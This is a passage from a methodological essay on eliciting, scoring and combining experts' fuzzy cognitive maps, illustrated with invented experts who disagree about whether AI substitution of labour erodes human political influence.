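The original map led to peace for 19.3% of the inputs and the signs-only map for 14.7%. Some combinations of inputs are much less likely to occur than others, so these percentages are not probabilities of peace. In both versions, peace tended to go with the same conditions, including geographical distance, nuclear deterrence and a shared culture. Osoba and Kosko conclude that the map is reasonably robust to errors in the strengths of its links.

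The two percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they don't show whether the same inputs led to peace both times. At least 4.6% of the inputs must have given a different result, and as many as 34% could have if no input led to peace in both versions. For example, in the original map, fear promotes war with a strength of 0.3 and shared culture reduces it with a strength of 0.1, so their net effect is to promote war if nothing else is involved. With signs only, the two cancel out, which could change the result.

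Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) returned to the same theory in *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 to extract maps from sections of an essay by Allison, then combined the maps in several ways. Seven of the eight resulting maps predicted some kind of war when the rising power's ambition and sense of entitlement stayed on. This agreement is less impressive than agreement between independent experts, because all eight maps came from one essay.

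For the three experts, strengths matter only where a concept has several causes. In the maps of Experts 1 and 2, no concept other than substitution, which is held at 1, has more than one cause, so their predictions would be the same whatever the strengths. Human influence has four causes in Expert 3's map. If substitution and reliability are both held at 1, three of the causes push human influence down and one pushes it up, so it falls. But if Expert 3 gave reliability's effect on human influence a strength of 0.9 and each of the other three links a strength of 0.2, the sum would be +0.3 and human influence would rise. A researcher could save the experts some effort by asking for strengths only where a concept has causes that push it in opposite directions.

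### Choices that the experts never made

The experts supply the links, but the researcher usually picks the squashing function. Koutsellis (2022), in *Parameter analysis for sigmoid and hyperbolic transfer functions*, reports that researchers don't agree on which one to use, although the choice can be critical to the results.

Comparing predictions can completely hide the disagreement between the three experts. With Osoba and Kosko's on/off rule and substitution held on, all three maps end up with every other concept off, whether those concepts started on or off. Expert 2 included a link to show that weak bargaining power makes the state more responsive. But a concept that is off passes nothing along its links, so under this rule the link can only make the state less responsive when bargaining power is strong. Osoba and Kosko describe getting round this by adding an opposite for each concept,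 such as "workers' weakness", but that doubles the number of concepts.

The logistic curve has a different pitfall, which is that the final values alone can make the experts' positions look reversed. With a slope of 1 and substitution held at 1, human influence settles at 0.638 in Expert 1's map and 0.607 in Expert 2's, which makes Expert 1 look like the optimist. The researcher needs a second run with substitution held at 0, which gives 0.651 for Expert 1 and 0.593 for Expert 2. Compared with this baseline, substitution lowers human influence by 0.013 in Expert 1's map and raises it by 0.013 in Expert 2's, which matches the experts' real positions. With a steeper slope of 5, the fall is 0.06 and the rise is 0.33, about five times as large, although neither expert has said anything about the size of the effects.

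The slope can determine whether a loss of influence is permanent. Suppose a researcher runs Expert 1's map with the hyperbolic tangent, holds substitution at 1 for a while and then releases it. With a slope of 0.5, the effects weaken each time they go round the loop, and every concept returns to 0. With a slope of 2, substitution stays at about 0.96 and human influence at −0.96. Expert 1's beliefs are the same in both runs, but the first result is a temporary setback and the second is disempowerment.

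With the steeper slope, the result also depends on the starting values. If the map starts close enough to the opposite fixed point, with low substitution and high human influence, it can settle there instead. *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) describes a similar pattern for the logistic curve, where small slopes guarantee a single fixed point and large ones produce several. Knight, Lloyd and Penn (2014) write in *Linear and sigmoidal fuzzy cognitive maps* that a map used for prediction should ideally have one stable fixed point. But they observe that researchers have paid little attention to whether their maps have one, or to how much the results depend on how they run the maps.

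The steps don't correspond to any length of time. Every link takes exactly one step, whether it represents a firm replacing staff or a parliament passing a law. The cycle in Expert 2's map takes eight steps. If Expert 2 had added voter pressure to the loop as another concept, with a plus link on either side, the loop would have five links and the cycle would take ten steps. A common variant of the update rule adds each concept's previous value to the sum, so that concepts change more gradually, and this lengthens the original cycle to 16 steps. A researcher can therefore compare the direction of the changes the experts predict, and perhaps whether those changes last, but not when the experts expect them to happen.

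People might not agree with the predictions of their own maps, either. Moore (2025), in *From Model to Behavior*, compared structural features of people's fuzzy cognitive maps with their answers to a survey about their behaviour and found no connection. Moore suggests this is partly because it is difficult to get high-quality maps from individuals. It makes sense to ask experts for their own predictions in each scenario before running their maps. If Expert 1 expects human influence to recover after substitution is released, either her map is missing something or she hasn't noticed what follows from her beliefs.

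### Counting wrongly inferred effects

Some researchers prefer to analyse only a map's structure. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (2016) does so to avoid introducing "artifactual dynamics", or behaviour that comes from the simulation method. Research on algorithms that infer causal graphs from data has structural measures that still account for what a graph implies about cause and effect.

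The usual measure in that field is the structural Hamming distance, which counts the pairs of concepts that two graphs connect differently. A reversed link counts as one difference here but as two in the distance ratio. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, objected that this distance is a poor measure of how well a graph predicts the effects of interventions. Their structural intervention distance assumes that one graph is right and counts the effects that someone using the other graph would get wrong. This person uses the graph to choose which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect from data. In the basic version, these are the direct causes of the variable that the intervention changes.

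For an example without loops, take three concepts from the experts' list and three simple maps:

- **Map A** has links from AI reliability to AI substitution and from substitution to human influence.
- **Map B** is the same but adds a direct link from reliability to human influence.
- **Map C** is the same as Map A but reverses the first link, perhaps because companies that use AI more find and fix more of its faults.

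Maps B and C each have a structural Hamming distance of 1 from Map A. But if Map A is right, the structural intervention distance is 0 for Map B and 3 for Map C, out of six possible effects.

Someone using Map C would make three mistakes. They would assume that reliability can't affect substitution, because their map has substitution causing reliability. They would adjust for substitution when estimating how reliability affects human influence, which removes the only path through which reliability has that effect. They would also conclude from the correlation between substitution and reliability that substitution makes AI more reliable. Someone using Map B would make no mistakes, since with enough data they would find that the extra link has no effect.

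The distance between two maps depends on which one is assumed to be right. If Map B is right, someone using Map A gets one effect wrong. After adjusting for substitution, they would find that reliability and human influence are still associated, and take this as evidence that human influence affects reliability. With experts, nobody knows whose map is right, so a researcher should calculate the distance in both directions. A distance of 0 in one direction still doesn't mean the experts agree, because an expert who draws an extra link usually believes it has an effect.

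Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) generalise the idea in *Adjustment Identification Distance* by letting the researcher choose how the graph's imaginary user decides what to adjust for. The structural intervention distance is the special case in which the user adjusts for direct causes. If the user also adjusts for indirect causes, the mistake with Map A disappears, because Maps A and B put the concepts in the same causal order. The researcher can also count only the effects that matter for the question. If these are the two effects on human influence, a user of Map C gets one of them wrong when Map A is right.

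These distances have two drawbacks for a panel of experts. They ignore whether an effect is positive or negative, because the graph determines only how to estimate the effect, and its sign comes from the data. They also require graphs without feedback loops. As Henckel and colleagues explain, the basic method relies on a concept being unable to affect its own causes, which is true only without loops. In Expert 1's map, limits on AI are a cause of substitution, so the method would wrongly treat substitution as having no effect on limits, when it affects them through bargaining power and responsiveness. The same mistake would occur at all four links in the loop, so the distance from Expert 1's map to itself would be at least 4.

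Wahl and Runge note that one of their measures could extend to graphs with loops, given a suitable rule for which variables become unrelated once others are held fixed. The extended measure would still ignore whether each link is positive or negative.

A simpler comparison, from *A Causal Energy Prior for Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), checks whether intervening on one concept can affect another. For every pair of concepts, the researcher asks whether a path of links leads from the first to the second. The paper uses this for graphs without loops, but it works for the experts' maps too. Experts 1 and 2 agree on all 30 pairs, since their maps differ only in a sign. Experts 1 and 3 disagree on four. Expert 1 thinks that AI reliability affects substitution and, through it, bargaining power, responsiveness and limits, while Expert 3 thinks it affects none of them. The three direct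 links that Expert 3 adds create no further disagreements, because in Expert 1's map the same causes already reach human influence by longer routes.

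## Finding the links and signs in dispute

Experts 1 and 2 make opposite predictions about human influence, but a researcher can't tell from the predictions alone which of their beliefs is responsible. The researcher can list the links that experts treat differently by comparing every cell of the link matrices across the whole panel. Some of these differences will turn out to be gaps in someone's map or claims about different circumstances, so the researcher also has to check which are real disputes.

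### What experts can dispute about a link

Experts can disagree about five things:

- whether the link exists, as when Expert 3 thinks reliable AI adds to human influence directly and the others draw no such link
- which way it runs, if one expert thinks strong workers make the state responsive and another thinks a responsive state makes workers strong, for example by protecting the right to strike
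- its sign, as with Experts 1 and 2
- its strength, if both think limits on deployment slow substitution but one expects a large effect and the other a small one
- the conditions under which it holds, if one expert thinks weak workers lose the state's attention everywhere and another thinks this happens only where elections don't matter

These kinds of dispute can be hard to tell apart. An expert who thinks an effect is tiny may leave the link out, which makes a dispute about strength look like one about whether the link exists. Two experts who draw a link in opposite directions may both be right, in which case the two links form a loop. They disagree only if at least one of them rejects the other's link.

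*The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions* (Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann, 2022) lists the differences that Langfield-Smith and Wirth identified: people can use different concepts, hold different beliefs about them, or hold the same beliefs with different strengths. The list has no separate category for sign, so a researcher who followed it might record the dispute between Experts 1 and 2 as a large difference in strength.

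Maps with only plus and minus signs can reveal disputes about a link's existence, direction and sign. To find disputes about its strength or conditions, the researcher has to ask more questions.

### Scoring each link

The simplest scores are counts: how many experts drew the link, and how many of them marked it plus or minus. If a share $p$ of the panel drew a plus link and a share $q$ drew a minus link, then

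$$\text{average}=p-q\qquad \text{variance}=p+q-(p-q)^2$$

Another option is entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess a randomly chosen expert's answer. With $z$ as the share who drew no link, it is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-q\log_2 q-z\log_2 z$$

where any term with a share of 0 counts as 0. The table gives all these scores for the nine links that at least one of the three experts drew.

| Link | Experts 1, 2, 3 | Drew it | Plus / minus | Average | Variance | Entropy | Dispute |
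|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| AI substitution → bargaining power | −1, −1, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0 / 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| State responsiveness → limits on AI | +1, +1, +1 | 3 of 3 | 3 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Limits on AI → AI substitution | −1, −1, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0 / 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| State responsiveness → human influence | +1, +1, +1 | 3 of 3 | 3 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
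| Bargaining power → state responsiveness | +1, −1, +1 | 3 of 3 | 2 / 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.92 | Sign |
| AI reliability → AI substitution | +1, +1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 2 / 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.92 | Existence |
| AI reliability → human influence | 0, 0, +1 | 1 of 3 | 1 / 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.92 | Existence |
| Bargaining power → human influence | 0, 0, +1 | 1 of 3 | 1 / 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.92 | Existence |
| AI substitution → human influence | 0, 0, −1 | 1 of 3 | 0 / 1 | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.92 | Existence |

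The experts agree on four links, disagree about the sign of one, and disagree about whether the other four exist. Variance ranks the sign dispute clearly highest. Entropy gives all five disputed links the same score because each split the experts two to one, and it doesn't account for plus and minus being further apart than plus and no link.

With larger panels, the two scores can rank links in opposite orders. Suppose 18 of 20 experts mark a link plus and two mark it minus. The variance is 0.36 and the entropy is 0.47. If ten experts mark the link plus and ten leave it out, the variance falls to 0.25 but the entropy rises to 1. A researcher looking for experts who contradict each other would prefer variance, while one looking for questions that split the panel evenly would prefer entropy. It seems best to sort the links by whichever score suits the purpose and publish the counts, so that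 anyone can calculate the other score.

Osoba and Kosko calculate the variance by dividing by the number of experts minus one, as statisticians do for samples. This gives 1.33 and 0.33 instead of 0.89 and 0.22 but doesn't change the order. Strength ratings, however, can change it. If the three experts all thought that bargaining power had only a slight effect on the state, and rated it 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, the variance would fall to 0.04, well below that of a link that one expert drew at full strength. The researcher should therefore count the signs separately even if the experts have also rated strengths.

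### Why averaging hides disputes

The links from bargaining power to state responsiveness and from AI reliability to human influence both average 0.33. All three experts think bargaining power affects state responsiveness, but two think the effect is positive and one thinks it is negative. Only Expert 3 thinks AI reliability directly affects human influence, and that expert thinks the effect is positive. In an averaged map, both links look like weak positive effects, though no expert holds that view of either link.

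The second 0.33 also depends on counting a missing link as 0. Osoba and Kosko do this, reasoning that an expert who leaves out a concept implies that it isn't causally relevant. But according to *How to Combine Models?* (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2023), the usual method averages each link only over the maps that contain it. The link from reliability to human influence then has a strength of 1, three times that of the link from bargaining power to responsiveness, so Expert 3's personal opinion becomes one of the strongest claims in the combined map.

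Schuerkamp and colleagues are concerned that this method can pass on one person's mistakes. In their example, a participant believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that it does more harm than good, and the combined map keeps that belief even if it is wrong. The combined map also doesn't distinguish this link from one that everybody drew, which is a problem for a researcher looking for disputes.

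Adding opposite concepts, as Osoba and Kosko describe, would also stop plus and minus links from cancelling out. Expert 2's link would then run from bargaining power to "state indifference", in a different cell from the link that Experts 1 and 3 drew. The averaged map would contain both links, with strengths of 0.33 and 0.67 respectively. Counting plus and minus links separately preserves the same information without the extra concepts.

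### Voting on links

A researcher can let the experts vote on which links to include, instead of averaging. Schuerkamp and colleagues compare three voting rules on nine criteria. The union keeps every link that anyone drew, the majority rule keeps those that more than half the experts drew, and the intersection keeps only those that everyone drew. Six of the criteria test whether a property that all the individual maps share survives in the combined map.

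| Criterion | What it requires of the combined map | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Unanimous | Includes every link that all experts drew | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grounded | Includes no link that nobody drew | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous | Doesn't depend on which expert drew which map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflexivity | Every concept still affects itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
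| Irreflexivity | Still no concept affects itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Every two-step path still has a direct link as well | No | No | Yes |
| Connectedness | Every concept can still reach every other | Yes | No | No |
| Cyclic | Still has a feedback loop | Yes | No | No |
| Acyclic | Still has no feedback loops | No | No | Yes |

The union and the intersection each meet seven criteria and the majority rule meets five, but meeting more criteria doesn't necessarily make a method better. Schuerkamp and colleagues advise against trying to preserve transitivity, since a good map distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. Anonymity may be undesirable if the experts know about different things. For example, a political scientist's view of what makes states responsive should perhaps count for more than a computer scientist's. The criteria also cover only which links to include,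 so a method could meet every criterion that matters to the researcher and still produce a map that doesn't show the dispute between Experts 1 and 2 over a sign.

The union of the three experts' maps has nine links. The majority rule, if it also decides the signs, gives Expert 1's map, so it drops Expert 2's objection and all three of Expert 3's extra links. The intersection has only four links if the signs have to match, and these don't form a loop, even though all three experts believe in a feedback loop.

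Voting can also create a loop that nobody believes in. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks three experts about famine. All three agree that rainfall affects crop yields, but they disagree about the rest:

- The first thinks crop yields affect famine, which affects political conflict.
- The second thinks famine affects political conflict, which affects crop yields.
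- The third thinks political conflict affects crop yields, which affect famine.

Each of the three disputed links has two votes out of three, so the majority map loops from crop yields to famine to conflict and back to crop yields, even though none of the experts drew a loop.

Bradley and colleagues prove that this is not just a flaw of majority voting. With three or more concepts, no method can do all of the following:

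- accept any combination of maps without loops
- always produce a map without loops
- decide each link only from the experts' views on that link, without favouring either its presence or its absence
- avoid simply copying the map of one fixed expert

The theorem doesn't directly apply to maps that allow feedback, because a loop in the combined map isn't a contradiction there. But voting on signs causes a similar problem. Suppose a different panel of three experts all draw the loop in Expert 1's map, but each changes a different sign. One thinks AI substitution strengthens workers, because those who remain are hard to replace. Another agrees with Expert 2 that weaker workers make the state more responsive. The third thinks a responsive state loosens the limits on AI, because citizens want cheap services.

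Each of these loops has one changed sign, so all three experts believe the loop is balancing. But each changed sign is outvoted two to one, so the majority map has Expert 1's reinforcing loop. If the researcher holds substitution at 1, all three experts' maps predict tighter limits on AI, but the majority map predicts looser ones. Averaging gives the same result because the averages have the same signs as the majority.

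Bradley and colleagues discuss several ways around their theorem. One is to keep a link only if more than $(m-1)/m$ of the experts support it, where $m$ is the number of concepts. This rules out loops but may leave very few links, since with six concepts a link needs support from at least 17 of 20 experts, or from all three in a panel of three. Loops also can't arise if the experts agree on the order in which events happen and allow only earlier events to affect later ones.

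Majority voting is also safe if the experts can be lined up so that, for every link, those who accept it are all on one side of those who don't. The majority map is then the middle expert's map. If signs are treated the same way, Experts 1 to 3 fit this pattern in the order 2, 1, 3, which explains why the vote returned Expert 1's map. The panel with three different changed signs doesn't fit it, because each expert would have to be at one end of the line.

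Link-by-link voting can also lose an effect that every expert accepts, which would be a problem for a panel on disempowerment. Suppose three experts agree that AI substitution reduces human influence, but one thinks it does so through workers, another through the state, and the third through culture. Each link then gets one vote out of three, so the majority map is empty. Bradley and colleagues point out this kind of case but don't offer a solution.

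### When two maps are compatible

A more cautious approach is to combine maps only where they don't contradict each other. This also helps locate disputes, because the experts disagree wherever their maps can't be combined. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) defines compatibility for models that contain both links and equations that determine a concept's value from its causes.

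Two models are fully compatible if, for every concept they share that has causes within the models, one model is at least as informative as the other. In the basic version, the more informative model has to meet three conditions:

1. The direct causes of the concept in the simpler model are its nearest shared causes in the more detailed one. The detailed model can add steps in between, but it can't have further shared concepts that affect the concept directly.
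2. Outside influences reach the concept only through those causes.
3. If all the other shared concepts have the same values in both models, so does this one.

The combined model then takes each concept's equation from the more informative model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the result has no loops and preserves the conclusions of both models. They avoid the impossibility theorem by combining only compatible models and by dropping the requirement to treat the presence and absence of a link equally.

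The method covers only models without feedback, so to apply it to the invented experts, the researcher could set aside the link from limits to substitution, on which they all agree. Expert 4's map, which adds voter pressure between bargaining power and responsiveness, is then compatible with Expert 1's, and their combined map is the same as Expert 4's. This resolves the difference in detail without removing any concepts. The maps of Experts 1 and 2 fail the third condition at state responsiveness, because the same fall in bargaining power has opposite effects in each. The maps of Experts 1 and 3 are incompatible at AI substitution and human influence, because they give those concepts different direct causes.

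The test thus identifies the concepts whose causes are in dispute. Expert 3's three extra links to human influence count as one incompatibility, which is arguably more accurate than calling them three separate disputes. The researcher can then divide the maps into parts and combine the compatible ones. But signs contain less information than equations, so signed maps can prove that two experts are incompatible but not that they are compatible.

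Pairwise tests are not enough for a panel. Expert 5, who put minus signs on the links into and out of voter pressure, is also compatible with Expert 1, because two minus signs multiply to a plus, but Experts 4 and 5 contradict each other about voter pressure. For larger groups, Alrajeh and colleagues therefore require every subgroup to be compatible, and each model to be compatible with the combination of all the others.

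If some maps remain incompatible, a policymaker can keep them separate and assign a probability to each. Alrajeh and colleagues start with a degree of confidence in each expert and then rule out the cases in which incompatible experts are both right. If the policymaker gives each of Experts 1 to 3 an even chance of being right, each map gets a probability of 1/3, because no two of them are compatible. With substitution held at 1, human influence falls with a probability of 2/3 and rises with a probability of 1/3. An averaged map is less informative because it shows only the fall.

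The calculation assumes that at least one expert is right and that the experts are right or wrong independently of one another, which is doubtful if they have all read the same papers. It can also represent an expert's own doubts. If someone is 70% sure that a link is plus and otherwise thinks it is minus, the researcher can enter two maps with those probabilities. A single link with a strength of 0.4 would make this person look confident that the effect is weak.

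### What a missing link means

These methods treat a missing link as a belief that there is no effect. Expert 1 may have rejected the link from AI reliability to human influence, but she may also have never considered it, thought it was outside her subject, or found the effect too obvious to mention. Pluchinotta and colleagues argue that people see a system from their own point of view and can miss consequences that cross the boundary they have drawn around it. If so, many links are probably missing from experts' maps because the experts didn't think of them.

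Expert 1 contradicts Expert 3 only if she considered the link and rejected it. If she thought it was too obvious to mention, she agrees with Expert 3, although their matrices differ. One of the two averaging methods counts a missing link as 0, which treats it as a rejection. The other averages only over the maps that contain the link, which treats a missing link as no opinion.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, solve the problem by having the researcher also record, for each concept $C$, the set $G(C)$ of everything the expert considered as a possible cause of $C$. This set includes every cause the expert accepted, and the expert rejected the others in it. The expert didn't consider anything outside the set.

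One expert's model "can explain" another's view of a concept if the first expert considered every cause that the second did and some background conditions in the first model would produce each result in the second. In one example, a scientist consults two specialists about a chemical reaction. One has studied how temperature affects the reaction and thinks it needs at least 9 units of the two ingredients combined when freezing, 5 when cool and 4 when hot. The other specialises in how one of the ingredients forms, has never considered temperature as a cause of the reaction itself, and thinks the threshold is always 5.

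These two models are incompatible under the definition in Alrajeh and colleagues. But the first specialist would expect the threshold of 5 at a cool temperature, so Friedenberg and Halpern use the first specialist's rule for the reaction and the second specialist's rule for how the ingredient forms.

The same information would show which of the four existence disputes among the invented experts are real and which are only apparent. Expert 3 considered the link from reliability to substitution and rejected it, so that dispute is real. If Experts 1 and 2 never thought about direct effects on human influence, the other three disputes may disappear once someone mentions those links to them.

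Combining specialists' maps can also reveal a feedback loop that none of them noticed. Suppose an economist thinks that substitution weakens workers and that unresponsive governments loosen limits on AI, but treats everything else as given. A political scientist thinks that weak workers make the state less responsive and that loose limits lead to more substitution. Neither map contains a loop, but together they form Expert 1's reinforcing loop. Friedenberg and Halpern give an abstract example of this and treat the loop as a problem, because their method is meant for models without feedback. In a study of disempowerment, the loop could be the most important finding. Unlike the loop in the famine example, it comes from claims that don't conflict.

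### Asking about every pair

The most thorough remedy is to ask every expert about every possible link, with "plus", "minus", "no effect" and "don't know" as separate answers. It would help to add "it depends" and "outside my subject", since both call for a follow-up question and neither means that the expert rejects the link.

The wording of the question also matters. If a researcher asks Expert 1 whether AI substitution affects human influence, she will say yes, because in her map substitution weakens workers and makes the state less responsive. Recording this as a direct link would make her appear to agree with Expert 3. A better question is whether substitution would affect human influence if bargaining power, responsiveness and everything else on the list stayed the same.

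"Don't know" answers should not count as 0 in the scores. The researcher can leave them out and report how many experts gave a view. If Experts 1 and 2 answered "don't know" about the link between reliability and human influence, the score would rest on Expert 3 alone, and calling the link unanimous or disputed would be misleading.

At 20 seconds per question, six concepts take ten minutes (30 questions) and twenty concepts take more than two hours (380 questions). Laukkanen warns that the number of comparisons soon becomes too high for reliable answers, especially if people also have to specify the links, for example by giving a sign. Tired experts may answer "no effect" just to finish, which would bring back the ambiguity the questions are supposed to remove.

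A researcher can ask fewer questions by letting the experts draw their maps first, then asking each expert only about links that they left out but another expert drew. For the three invented experts, this takes seven questions, one to Expert 3 about reliability and substitution and three each to Experts 1 and 2 about the direct effects on human influence. Asking all three about every pair would take 90. But the researcher learns nothing about the 21 links that nobody drew, such as the link from human influence to limits on AI, which all three experts might accept if someone suggested it.

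Asking experts about links their colleagues drew could influence the answers. An expert who learns that a colleague drew a link may accept it out of politeness, or reject it because of who drew it. The researcher can reduce this influence by not naming the colleague and by mixing in a few links that nobody drew.

### When both signs are right

Experts 1 and 2 might also disagree about the sign only because they are thinking of different periods. In the first few years after AI displaces large numbers of workers, those workers still have votes, savings and unions, and a worried government may do more for them. Twenty years later, the government may have found other sources of revenue and have little reason to listen to them. If Expert 2 had the first period in mind and Expert 1 the second, they could both be right. Osoba and Kosko note that causal relations in social science tend to change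 over time, but a map with one fixed sign per link can't show such a change.

The sign could also depend on how far bargaining power has already fallen. A moderate loss might alarm the government while workers can still cause trouble, but a severe loss might leave workers easy to ignore. Two experts who agree on this could then draw the link with opposite signs, one plus and one minus, because one has a moderate loss in mind and the other a severe loss.

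Differences in place can have the same effect. Alrajeh and colleagues use an earlier study to build two models of radicalisation in American prisons, one for a Pennsylvania prison and one for the Texas prison system. The models give completely different causes for the state of order. In Pennsylvania these are corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam, while in Texas they are rapid growth in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to help keep order, and prisoners' sense of deprivation.

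These models are not fully compatible, but Alrajeh and colleagues observe that the experts may not disagree. Each may have focused on different causes, and a fuller model could include all six. Under a looser definition, the models are partly compatible, and the researcher can combine them by assuming default values for the causes that only one expert mentions. The combined model does not specify what happens when both sets of causes change at once, because neither expert provided that information.

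The researcher can test whether a sign dispute is of this kind by giving both experts the same specific case. For example, the researcher could ask whether a democratic government would do more or less for workers five years after AI had taken over half of today's jobs, and then ask the same about twenty years after. If the experts agree on both answers, the researcher can record separate links for the short and long term. If they still give opposite answers for the same country and period, the sign dispute is real.

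A researcher who adds enough conditions can reconcile almost any two experts, and so risks explaining away real disagreements. Friedenberg and Halpern propose counting how many different background conditions one model needs to account for the other expert's results. In one of their examples, a single condition explains everything the other expert observed, while in another the model needs about 30, each chosen to fit a particular result. Friedenberg and Halpern would be more hesitant to combine the second pair of models. If Experts 1 and 2 can agree by distinguishing the short term from the long term, their agreement is probably real. If they need a new exception for every country the researcher mentions, they most likely disagree about how governments respond to workers with little power.

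## Which disputed links drive the disagreement

A real dispute about a link may not affect what the experts predict. Experts 1 to 3 differ on five links, and a researcher who has an hour with them needs to know which to discuss. The swap test is a simple way to find out. The researcher replaces one link in an expert's map with another expert's version, reruns the map and checks whether the prediction changes.

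### Swapping one link at a time

In the runs below, as in the earlier predictions, concepts can fall, stay the same or rise, and AI substitution stays at 1. In Expert 1's map, human influence falls. If she adopts Expert 2's sign for the link from bargaining power to state responsiveness, human influence rises instead.

The other four swaps don't change her prediction. Removing her link from AI reliability to substitution has no effect because substitution stays at 1 anyway. Adding Expert 3's link from reliability to human influence has no effect because reliability stays at 0. Adding either of Expert 3's other two direct links to human influence, from bargaining power or from substitution, has no effect because both push human influence down, and it is already falling in Expert 1's map.

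| Link swapped | In Expert 1's map | In Expert 2's map | In Expert 3's map |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| None | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Bargaining power → state responsiveness | **Rises** | **Falls** | Falls |
| AI reliability → AI substitution | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| AI reliability → human influence | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Bargaining power → human influence | Falls | **No change** | Falls |
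| AI substitution → human influence | Falls | **No change** | Falls |

Using Expert 2's sign reverses Expert 1's prediction but not Expert 3's. In Expert 3's map, state responsiveness and limits on AI now rise, but human influence still falls. The more responsive state raises human influence, while substitution and weaker bargaining power directly lower it.

Adding either of these direct links to Expert 2's map cancels the benefit of a more responsive state, and adding both makes human influence fall. Expert 2 could therefore come to agree with Expert 1's prediction without changing his mind about how governments treat weak workers. The importance of a link depends on the rest of the map, so the researcher should test each swap in every expert's map.

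Whether a disputed link matters also depends on the question. If the researcher stops holding substitution at 1 once the other concepts have settled, human influence stays at −1 in Expert 3's original map. If the link is given Expert 2's sign, human influence swings between −1 and 1 in an eight-step cycle. So the sign doesn't affect whether Expert 3 predicts an initial loss of influence, but it does affect whether the loss lasts. The table above doesn't show this.

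A researcher can explain some disagreements only by changing two links together. With reliability held at 1 and substitution free to change, human influence falls in Expert 1's map and rises in Expert 3's. If the researcher removes Expert 1's link from reliability to substitution, human influence stays at 0. If the researcher keeps that link but adds Expert 3's link from reliability to human influence, the two effects cancel out and human influence again ends at 0. Human influence rises, as in Expert 3's map, only when the researcher makes both changes.

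The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests something similar for probabilities. A person can put their own probabilities into the structure of someone else's model and see the result. That would show whether two people disagree because of the structure or because of the probabilities.

### Testing every combination

Five disputed links with two versions each give 32 possible maps, which a computer can run almost instantly. Running all of them is called a full factorial experiment. When substitution is held at 1, human influence falls in 20 of the maps, doesn't change in 8 and rises in 4.

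To find out how much each link contributes, the researcher codes its two versions as −1 and +1. If $z_i$ is the code for link $i$ and $y$ is the predicted change in human influence, then with $k$ disputed links

$$q_i=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum z_i\,y\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum z_i z_j\,y$$

where each sum runs over all the maps. $q_i$ measures the effect of one link, and $q_{ij}$ measures how far the effect of one link depends on another. Larger combinations work the same way. Each one's share of the variance in the predictions is its squared $q$ divided by the sum of all the squared $q$s.

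The disputed sign accounts for 50% of the variance by itself. The direct links from bargaining power and substitution to human influence account for 12.5% each. The remaining 25% comes from interactions between the sign and each of these direct links, because the links affect the result only when the sign is minus. The two reliability links contribute nothing.

Lavin and Giabbanelli (2017) developed this approach in *Analyzing and Simplifying Model Uncertainty in Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* for maps in which each link has a range of possible strengths, for example because participants disagree. They test only the two ends of each range. A link's score is the variance it causes by itself plus the variance from every combination that includes it. The disputed sign scores 75% by this method, and each of the two direct links scores 25%. The scores total more than 100% because each combination counts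 towards both of its links.

If a link scores below a threshold, such as 5%, the researcher can fix it at any value in its range without much effect on the predictions. Lavin and Giabbanelli tried this on three published maps, first counting only the outcomes the maps' creators had chosen and then counting every concept as an outcome.

| Map | Links | Links they could fix, chosen outcomes | Links they could fix, every concept |
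|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Security system | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Radiotherapy planning | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Obesity | 25 | 12 | 11 |

About half of the uncertain links in each map hardly mattered for the chosen outcomes. If the same is true of maps of AI, experts could leave many of their disputes unresolved and still settle the question they care about. The researcher needs to name that question first, because it determines which links matter. In the security map, half of the links were unimportant for one outcome, but every link was important for at least one concept.

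The researcher also can't identify the important links by their closeness to the outcome. In the security map, two of the links leading directly to the outcome scored only 0.52% and 0.75%.

### The cost of running every map

Each additional uncertain link doubles the number of runs. Analysing the security map took about 0.02 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and the radiotherapy map took under six seconds. The obesity map required about 34 million runs, which took 28 hours on a computer cluster with one chosen outcome and more than 260 hours with every concept as an outcome. Lavin and Giabbanelli suggest using the method during workshops, so that participants can spend their time on the links that matter. Using it in a workshop is feasible for maps with up to about 14 uncertain links.

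A researcher studying only the disagreement can save time by varying only the disputed links. Varying these five links would take 32 runs, compared with 512 for all nine links in the experts' maps.

A fractional design also saves time by testing only some of the combinations, but it can mislead when the effect of one link depends on another. With substitution held at 1, only three of the disputed links matter, so there are eight combinations. Suppose the researcher tests only four of them, pairing Expert 2's minus sign with both direct links and with neither, and the plus sign with each direct link alone. All three links then appear equally important. If the researcher tests the other four instead, the direct links appear to have no effect. Both conclusions are wrong, and the researcher couldn't tell this from the four results.

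The full factorial experiment has a different weakness. Only three of its 32 maps belong to one of the experts, and nobody believes the rest. The direct links score 25% because they matter in maps with Expert 2's minus sign, but they make no difference to Expert 1's prediction as long as she keeps her own sign. Swapping links between two people's maps is a better way to prepare a conversation between them, while the experiment is more useful for planning a discussion with a whole panel. Even then, Lavin and Giabbanelli warn that the two ends of a range may be outliers, in which case one eccentric participant could make a link look important.

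### Asking both sides what would change their minds

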